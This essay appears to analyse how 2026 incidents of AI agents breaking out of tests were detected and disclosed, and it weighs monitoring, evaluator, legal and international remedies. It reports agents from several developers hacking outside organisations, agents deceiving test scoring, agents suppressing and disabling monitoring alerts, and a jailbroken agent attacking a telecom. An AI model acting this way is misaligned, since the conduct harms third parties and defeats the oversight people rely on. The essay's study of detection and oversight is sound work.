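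### Anthropic, Google and the American government's websites

Anthropic, another leading American developer, disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, the earliest in April. It did not name the organisations. The search that found the break-ins covered more than 141,000 test runs, according to Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged*. Two of the three organisations had not detected the activity, which implies that the third had.

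The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's. Several other developers made similar disclosures in the weeks after the Hugging Face case, and the timing suggests that Hugging Face's alarm led companies to search records they might not otherwise have checked. If so, its monitoring indirectly exposed intrusions elsewhere that it could not have detected itself.

Google's case became known in September, when the Wall Street Journal reported that a Gemini model had reached the internet during a test of its cybersecurity skills and hacked three companies. Reporters have no sensors on other companies' networks, so presumably someone who knew about the incident talked or a document leaked. Metz and colleagues also include Meta among the developers whose models have carried out hacks.

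On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally, as Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Nine days later the company announced that its agents had visited American government websites in unexpected ways, using public information from the Census Bureau and two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises financial markets. It found no sign that the agents had entered accounts or changed anything.

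Transluce, an outside laboratory, had meanwhile found data on the open web that recorded some of the agents' activities, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026), an Associated Press report. Transluce concluded that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted something more serious, a crude hack of a Department of Education website, which failed. The department checked its systems and found no evidence of any impact.

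Transluce's discovery is the 2026 case most like the filter in Stockholm, because Transluce had no access to OpenAI's records and needed no permission from the developer or the victim. Agents sometimes leave public traces when they use public pages for their own purposes. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* cites OpenAI's example of agents turning wiki pages into message boards. Transluce's data may have come from such traces.

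The method has two limits that the Swedes also faced. Some of the activity Transluce found, including visits to websites of the Justice Department and several American states, was "not clearly attributable to OpenAI". Transluce also had a better idea of what it was looking at than a laboratory starting from nothing would have, because some of the agents in its data had already been identified.

### India's advisory of 15 October

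On 15 October, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued a warning it rated "Critical". AI developers had told the agency that, during research and testing, their agents had entered the live systems of several Indian organisations and read business records, some of them personal or confidential. According to Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*, none of the organisations had detected the intrusions. CERT-In also observed agents reusing the same exposed password in separate operations. A victim that had noticed the first intrusion could have changed the password.

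CERT-In did not name the developers, and Anthropic and Google did not say where the six organisations their models hacked were. Some of those six may be among the Indian organisations, so adding up the published numbers could count the same victim twice.

The agency also searched for intruders itself and found criminals using freely available AI tools to attack Indian companies for money. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a government detecting an AI incident on its own. The agency had the advantage of searching networks in its own country for attackers who were still active and sometimes returned to the same victims, whereas the developers' agents had mostly entered and left while carrying out some unrelated task.

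### October to December

The later cases include more incidents that the target or a third party noticed first. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that also maps data centres. Epoch AI noticed and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours Epoch AI received 487 messages, along with more than 36,000 requests to a test page it had prepared.

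The agents belonged to an experiment by another company, Trajectory Labs, which wanted to see how they would handle an impossible task. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this independently, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian-language article based on a report by the news site BleepingComputer. Epoch AI studies AI models and had hundreds of messages from the agents. If it could not identify the model, an ordinary company or a ministry would be unlikely to.

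Another attack, on a European telecommunications company, came to light because the attacker had carelessly left working files in a folder open to the internet. Malbear Labs, a security firm, found them during a routine search for such folders. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* reports that the folder contained more than 70 transcripts of the AI agent's sessions. From the files, Malbear could tell that the agent ran on DeepSeek Flash, a Chinese model, and how little its operator had needed to do. Malbear published its findings on 8 November.

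An outsider did identify the model, but only because it had the kind of internal record that a developer or operator normally keeps private. Malbear's account does not say whether it checked the agent's claims with any of the victims, and the agent's report that it obtained millions of patient records does not prove that it did.

In December, Perplexity, an AI search company, blocked an autonomous agent that was trying to obtain access keys to its cloud accounts. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that related attacks obtained such keys at two other companies.

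### Who noticed first, and how long it took

The table shows the delays in four of the incidents. The figures in brackets are the number of days since the event began.

| Incident | Event | First to notice | Developer knew | Affected party told | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | From April | One victim; Anthropic in the other two cases | By 30 July | By 30 July | 30 July (91 to 120 for the earliest) |
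| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI | By 12 August (54) | 10 September (83) | 24 September (97) |
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | Hugging Face, by 15 July (4) | 20 July (9) | 20 July (9) | 16 July (5); OpenAI's role on 21 July (10) |
| Epoch AI | From 20 October | Epoch AI | Unclear | Noticed it itself | By 16 November (27) |

The public heard soonest about the two incidents that the target had detected, partly because early detection limits the delay and partly because a target that finds an intruder can publish without asking anyone. When the developer found the incident, someone had to search the records and then decide whom to tell, and the target had to check the claim.

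IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a larger sample, compiled by Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems. Manifold listed 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm their operators did not intend. The median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12 per cent gave the exact model and version. Manifold has a commercial interest in the subject, but its median is not obviously exaggerated, since it lies between the 10 days it took for OpenAI's role at Hugging Face to emerge and the 97 days for the Medicare portal.

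When an incident came from a developer's own tests, the developer was usually the first to notice, because hardly anyone else was in a position to. The known exceptions are Hugging Face and one of Anthropic's three victims, with Transluce's finding as a partial third. But Metz and colleagues write that the agents acted largely without the companies knowing at the time, and OpenAI and Anthropic found most of their cases by going back through records.

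The model's developer played a much smaller part in discovering incidents where criminals used AI or another company ran the agents. Targets, security researchers and India's agency discovered those, and the developer may not have known that anything was wrong.

No government is known to have independently detected an incident from a developer's tests, although agents visited government websites in at least two countries. Australia learned of its case by email. The American agencies were responding to findings by OpenAI and Transluce. An intelligence service may have known about some of these incidents without telling the public or, as far as anyone can tell, the victims.

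### Incidents missing from the record

All these figures come from incidents that people noticed and made public. They don't directly show how many incidents remain unknown, and the known ones are probably not typical.

It also makes the delays look shorter than they are. Suppose that ten incidents happen at the start of every month for a year, and that half of them become public after one month and the other half after ten. By the end of the year, all 60 of the quick ones are public, but only 15 of the slow ones, those from January to March. In the public record, 80 per cent of incidents would have come out within a month, when the true share is half, and the average delay would be 2.8 months instead of 5.5. Manifold's list has this problem because it was complete only up to 30 October, so an incident from August could appear on it only if it had surfaced within two or three months. The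 true median is therefore probably longer than 70 days, even without counting the incidents that never surface.

The developers' searches of their test records give a rough estimate of how often victims notice an intrusion, because they find intrusions whether or not the victim noticed. The Hugging Face case can't be counted, because it is known about through the victim noticing. Anthropic's search found three victims, one of which had noticed, and OpenAI's found the Medicare portal, where nobody had. That makes one in four, and including the Indian organisations, none of which had noticed, would lower the share further.

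If victims detect roughly one in four intrusions, only the developer could find the other three, and they would stay hidden if it never searched its records. The sample is tiny, so the true ratio could be very different. The hidden intrusions may also be milder on average, though nobody can check that without finding them. Agents ran thousands of commands at Hugging Face and took control of important systems, whereas the agent in Australia read some files and left.

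Some incidents are known only to the people involved. By 25 September OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations, and it generally withholds their names when it thinks they need protection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes Hugging Face as the most severe case of its kind that the company has found. Many of the others may be trivial, since OpenAI also sends notices about design faults and visits that required some cleaning up. Outsiders cannot tell the serious cases from the trivial ones, and the notified organisations can decide whether to say anything.

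Incidents that never leave the developer's systems are even less likely to surface. When agents took over OpenAI's server in late June, the company told the software's maker about the weakness they had used and carried on. That episode became public as part of the explanation for the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had gone no further, no outside victim would have asked questions and no investigators would have been on the premises in August.

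The record also makes the most forthcoming companies look the worst. OpenAI has the longest list of incidents, but it has also searched billions of runs and published the results. A competitor with a clean record may have safer agents, or it may not have looked. Metz and colleagues name four developers in connection with such hacks: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. All four are American, and in the United States newspapers can report on them and outside laboratories can contradict them. DeepSeek's model appears in these cases because a criminal used it and left his files open. The absence of a reported escape from a test at DeepSeek or any other Chinese developer doesn't show that none has happened, just as the Soviet nuclear industry's equally clean public record before the evening of 28 April 1986 didn't show that it had had no accidents.

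## What could do for AI incidents what radiation monitors did in 1986?

The radiation station on Öland did not need Moscow's permission to operate, and Moscow could not switch it off. Most measures that governments and developers have adopted for AI incidents need the consent of the developer, its government or both. Victims' own records come closest to the independence of the Swedish instruments.

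### Pooling victims' records

After a break-in, a company's records may show which internet addresses the AI agent connected from, which commands it ran and which passwords it used. Investigators can rarely learn much from one victim's records, but a national cyber-security centre can collect records from many victims and look for overlaps. If the same rented server appears in the records of a hospital and a port, the same operator probably entered both. The centre can then send the server's address to other organisations so they can search their own records for it.

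One alert victim can therefore expose intrusions that the others missed. In the few cases of 2026 that allow an estimate, about one victim in four noticed. If every victim had that chance, independently of the rest, the probability that at least one of *n* victims notices would be

1 − 0.75^*n*

If each victim independently has a 25 per cent chance of detecting an incident, the chance that at least one does is 58 per cent for three victims and 94 per cent for ten. The true figure for a large group is probably lower, because organisations with the same security software tend to miss the same things.

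Some governments already require victims to report incidents. India gives organisations six hours from noticing an incident. The European Union's NIS2 directive, which covers sectors such as energy, transport and health, requires a warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller report within 72. National authorities then inform other affected member states. A centre that receives such reports must not dismiss one because similar organisations have noticed nothing, since an agent's connections are spread even less evenly than the rain that brought down the fallout. The Finnish headquarters made this mistake when it dismissed Kajaani's reading because nearby stations showed nothing.

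A developer that wants to hide an incident cannot remove records from its victims' machines, although the agent may have deleted some. The developer's government cannot suppress those records either if some victims are abroad. But the victims' own government may keep quiet. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and an intelligence agency that recognises a foreign developer's agents may prefer to keep watching them.

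Pooled records can't be used to detect an incident that stays inside the developer's systems, and even records from ten victims may trace an incident only as far as a rented server. Developers could make their tests easier to recognise by publishing the internet addresses that their agents use. This would help identify an agent that strayed from a research task, but not one working through someone else's account, because its traffic would come from other addresses.

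### Employees and whom they may tell

An employee can disclose an incident that has no outside victim, and can say when managers learned of it and what they decided. Satellites and victims' records could not provide this information. Google's three intrusions probably became public through an insider.

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies objected in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that no law yet regulated many of the risks they worried about. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, closes part of this gap. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, even if the developer has broken no law. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities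 pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to employees who report through it.

The Californian law protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company who can deal with the problem. It does not list journalists, outside evaluators or foreign governments. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026, goes further. It can protect workers who go public if the authorities have failed to act on their report, or if the workers reasonably believe the danger is imminent.

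A dispute at OpenAI in October shows why the list of recipients matters. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company dismissed three safety employees, and that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they violated its rules on sensitive information. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues "are afraid to speak". Whoever is right, California's list does not include evaluators.

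Employees are most useful when only the developer wants to hide an incident. If the government wants to hide it too, it can classify the information and prosecute anyone who passes it on. A leak may also come late, as Yaroshinskaya's copies of the Chernobyl protocols did. A single employee's account is hard to check without documents, so it is usually most useful for prompting someone with access to investigate.

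### Evaluators with desks inside the company

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such access in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Developers would place independent evaluators inside their companies, and Anthropic would do so whether or not others followed. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this.

Outside evaluators had usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research tests whether AI models deceive their developers and would gain work if developers adopted embedded evaluators, but the argument is sound. OpenAI never meant to release the model responsible for most of the attack, so there would have been no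 pre-release test.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. A Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, describes three tiers of access. METR has the highest. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, has the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

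OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations. METR will examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Transluce agreed to spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research, which has the broadest task, will look for attempts by models to subvert their controls during training, testing and internal use, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

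| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Substantive talks only with pre-approved employees, unless OpenAI is brought in first |
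| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Critics say OpenAI's arrangement falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen their access over time.

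Messages and casual conversations matter a great deal for discovering incidents. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a test did not need to be stopped. An outsider would most likely hear of such a decision from an employee who disagreed with it. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

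The right to report a refusal is valuable because readers would at least know where to ask questions. The evaluators' narrow assignments are a bigger weakness. A team examining one training run could miss an intrusion that began in another, and a team with a four-month contract could leave before anyone searched the relevant records. OpenAI needed up to 54 days to find the intrusion into the Medicare portal.

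Evaluators on the premises would make it harder for a developer to conceal an incident, since managers would have to mislead people who can inspect some of the records. But the developer invited the evaluators and can decline to renew their contracts. A government could also forbid publication on security grounds. Both programmes are voluntary and at American companies, so other countries learn nothing from them about a developer in China.

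Commercial ties are another difficulty. Anthropic's first partner was the consultancy Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years (Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026)). The two already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing significant ties of this sort. The objection is reasonable, because a consultancy with a lot of other business at stake would have a reason to soften a bad report.

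### Trade secrets and stolen keys

Developers object that evaluators could reveal trade secrets. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though NDTV adds that Anthropic became more open during the talks. The concern has some basis, because the way a company trained a model may be both a valuable secret and the reason the model misbehaved. An evaluator may then be unable to explain the cause without revealing the method.

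This is a much weaker reason to keep the incident itself secret. A notice to Services Australia could have included the date, the portal's address and the files the agent read without disclosing anything about how the model worked. METR's right to question redactions in public is a sensible safeguard for harder cases, since a company that overused redactions would draw attention to them.

Access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and later systematically probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Six more people add little risk at a company that already trusts a large staff, especially if they work on its hardware, as METR's team does at Anthropic. But METR also works with OpenAI, and an organisation that knows the secrets of several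 developers is a more attractive target than a single developer's safety team. Keeping the evidence on each developer's premises reduces that danger but also lets the developer control the evidence.

### Deadlines in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany

Legal reporting duties depend less on a developer's goodwill, because a company that stays silent risks a penalty. The three main laws define reportable incidents quite differently.

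The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The accompanying code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for an initial report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

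California's SB 53 applies above 10^26 operations and defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

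New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California but gives developers less time. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Deadline | Recipient | Are foreign governments told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | EU authorities can learn of an American developer's incident, but the law does not require them to tell countries outside the EU |
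| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No duty to tell them |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No duty to tell them |

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August. If all three laws had applied, OpenAI would have had to notify New York by 15 August, the AI Office by 17 August and California by 27 August. Services Australia, the victim, received its email on 10 September, two to four weeks after those deadlines. None of the laws would have required anyone to tell Australia. They also would not have made OpenAI find the intrusion sooner, because their deadlines run from discovery.

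The laws probably did not cover the case. An agent that reads non-sensitive files does not injure anyone or cause a billion dollars in damage. Even the attack on Hugging Face fits California's definitions poorly, unless the agents' attempts to deceive the test's scoring software meet the fourth definition. The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so OpenAI could argue that its internal research model was exempt.

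In October, OpenAI reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This fits California's fourth category better, but someone still has to decide whether it materially raised the risk of catastrophe, and initially that is the developer itself.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that a state can learn little from such a law. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, which he called one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) says the suit claims public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling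 state investigators.

Bonta wrote that the true extent of the violations was unknown because OpenAI had not been transparent. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI answered that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and that every major laboratory faced it. No court has tested Bonta's allegations. But if they are even partly right, a state with a reporting law, subpoenas and the developer within its borders still could not establish how many incidents there had been.

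A developer determined to conceal an incident might also accept the penalty. California's maximum is $1 million per violation and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a violation would cost them less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The law would deter concealment mainly through the risk of scandal, and only if an employee, victim or evaluator might expose the company.

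If the government itself wants to conceal an incident, domestic reporting laws can leave foreigners worse off, because the government learns of the incident early and doesn't have to share what it knows. Sweden learned nothing from the Soviet energy ministry's first report on Chernobyl. California exempts AI incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised annual summaries.

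### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Governments could tell each other about AI incidents directly. On 20 September, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The proposal did not include export controls on chips. Five days later the two governments announced a "bilateral communication channel". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares their announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House refers to "SI incidents", for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

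The channel's clearest use would be to prevent a misunderstanding. Suppose an American developer's agent breaks into a Chinese power company while looking for the answer to a test. The company would discover that passwords had been stolen by an intruder with American connections, and Beijing might suspect an attack by the US government. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A quick message through the channel might provide that assurance, if the recipient believed it.

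Washington could send that message only if the developer had found the intrusion and reported it. Washington would then have to decide that admitting the intrusion was better than staying silent, which is easiest when the other side has noticed the intruder or soon will. The channel would therefore mostly carry news of incidents that outside detection was about to reveal anyway. It might still save days, which could matter in a crisis.

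The governments left the practical details open. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asked whether the text defined an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. On 17 November, EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

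Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, Bessent had said the two countries would use the talks to create a direct alert channel for serious incidents and share methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he instead announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement did not appear in any written statement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks. Neither Bessent's remarks nor the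 Global Times account explained when a government would have to use the channel.

Other countries are not part of it, so Australia and India, which both had agents in their systems in 2026, would not receive a message sent between Washington and Beijing.

### SARS and the duty to answer

The Swedish diplomat in Moscow could ask questions in 1986, but no treaty obliged the Soviet agencies to answer. Governments later created such a duty in public health, after a state had tried to play down an outbreak.

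SARS, a severe respiratory disease, appeared in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. On 10 February 2003 the World Health Organization (WHO) received an email about a strange contagious disease there, which was said to have killed more than 100 people in a week. The WHO asked the Chinese government about it, and the next day the government reported 305 cases and five deaths. The rumour greatly exaggerated the deaths but was right about the outbreak. In April a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that hospitals in Beijing were treating many more patients than the government admitted. Within two weeks the authorities raised the city's case count from 37 to 339 and dismissed the health minister. SARS infected about 8,100 people worldwide, and 774 died.

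The International Health Regulations in force at the time required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The revised regulations of 2005 cover any event that might become an international emergency. They also contain a procedure for reports that do not come from the government concerned:

1. Under Article 9, the WHO may consider unofficial reports, such as a news story or a doctor's email. It must consult the state where the event is said to be happening, and try to have the report verified, before it acts.
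2. Under Article 10, the state must give an initial reply or acknowledgement within 24 hours, and supply the public health information it has.
3. The WHO offers to help assess the danger. If the state refuses, and the risk is serious enough, the WHO may tell other states what it knows.

The WHO can keep its source confidential when it has good reason, which protects an informant like Jiang. It also asks the government privately first, which protects a state that has done nothing wrong. This is the best answer to the fear of false accusations, and the Soviet accident rumour of 1988 shows that the fear is realistic. A similar system for AI incidents would also need to ask privately first, because the victim may misread the evidence. Hugging Face, for example, had excellent records and still described its intruder as an attacker running a campaign.

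The procedure had its hardest test at the start of COVID-19. On 31 December 2019 the WHO picked up a public notice from the health commission in Wuhan about cases of pneumonia, and an online disease-monitoring service carried similar reports. The WHO asked China for verification on 1 January. China replied on 3 January, about a day later than the regulations required, that there were 44 patients with pneumonia of unknown cause. The WHO informed other countries on 5 January.

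The reply left out what other countries most needed to know. On 3 January, the day China replied to the WHO, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in a private message. Chinese laboratories decoded the virus's genome in the first days of January, but scientists did not publish it until the 11th. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the disease was spreading between people until 20 January. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, a month after the first notice. The independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 concluded that the regulations constrained rapid action rather than helping it.

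The duty to answer thus established quickly that something was happening, but not how dangerous it was. Outsiders learned more once they could test for themselves. Thailand confirmed a case on 13 January, and after the genome was public any well-equipped laboratory could test for the virus. Outsiders may never be able to check an AI incident independently in this way, so a false or partial answer could stand for longer.

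No comparable rule covers AI. A body with such powers could have asked the US government to verify Transluce's discovery of agents on government websites, or a leaked email, within a day. Even a government with nothing to hide might learn something from the request, because it would have to question its AI developers. A government that lied would risk a victim or an employee later contradicting it. But states would first have to agree to answer such requests, and the United States left the WHO in January 2026.

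### Inspectors in the data centre

An inspector could check a government's answer against the computers themselves. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes an early scheme for checking how developers train models. Chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model being trained. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and the developer has to provide training records showing how the model in each snapshot was produced. Inspectors can then re-run parts of the training to check those records.

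To investigate incidents, inspectors would need records of what agents did as well as how developers trained them. A sealed device in the data centre could calculate a fingerprint of every batch of text and commands that goes into or comes out of a model. This is a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character of the record. The operator would keep the full records, and the inspector would keep the fingerprints. Later the inspector would pick some batches at random, ask for the full records and recalculate their fingerprints. If an employee or an agent had edited one of these records, the numbers would not match.

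Inspectors would need a larger sample to detect a smaller incident. Suppose misbehaving agents occupied 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre. Inspectors who checked the records of 300 randomly chosen chips would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 1,000. If the agents had occupied only ten chips, the inspectors would have to check about 26,000 for the same chance. They would also have to recognise misconduct in the records. They could perhaps use a program that searched the records on site and reported only whether agents had contacted forbidden addresses, which would protect most of the developer's secrets.

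A simpler version would monitor only the connections leaving the building. Nearly all the known intrusions of 2026 required an outside connection, so a device that recorded where data went could reveal contact with a foreign health agency even if the contents were encrypted. It would miss incidents that stayed inside the building, and it would need a way to pick out the few suspicious connections from a huge amount of ordinary traffic.

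Such a system could work against a developer that wanted to conceal an incident, provided the hardware resisted tampering, which current chips probably do not. It would be less reliable against a government, which could expel the inspectors or move the work to an undeclared facility, as Iraq did with its nuclear programme in the 1980s. IAEA inspectors regularly visited declared facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists worked on a weapons programme elsewhere on the same site. Satellites and power readings might help find a hidden data centre.

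Many people doubt that states would admit inspectors. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the Shenzhen meeting that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and Trump has opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. An AI data centre may serve a country's intelligence services as well as its companies, so a government has more reason to refuse inspectors there than at an ordinary power station.

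The sceptics are probably right about the next few years, but governments have changed their minds about inspectors before, as the Soviet Union did in the months after Chernobyl. It had long treated inspection on its territory as licensed espionage. In September 1986, at a conference in Stockholm, it agreed with 34 other states to allow short-notice inspections of military activities. A state could not refuse a valid request and had to let the inspectors in within 36 hours. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk the following August. Chernobyl was at most one influence among several, since the negotiations had begun in 1984 and Gorbachev wanted arms control for other reasons. The agreement let inspectors count troops and tanks, which foreign satellites could already partly observe, but it did not let them enter laboratories or read files.
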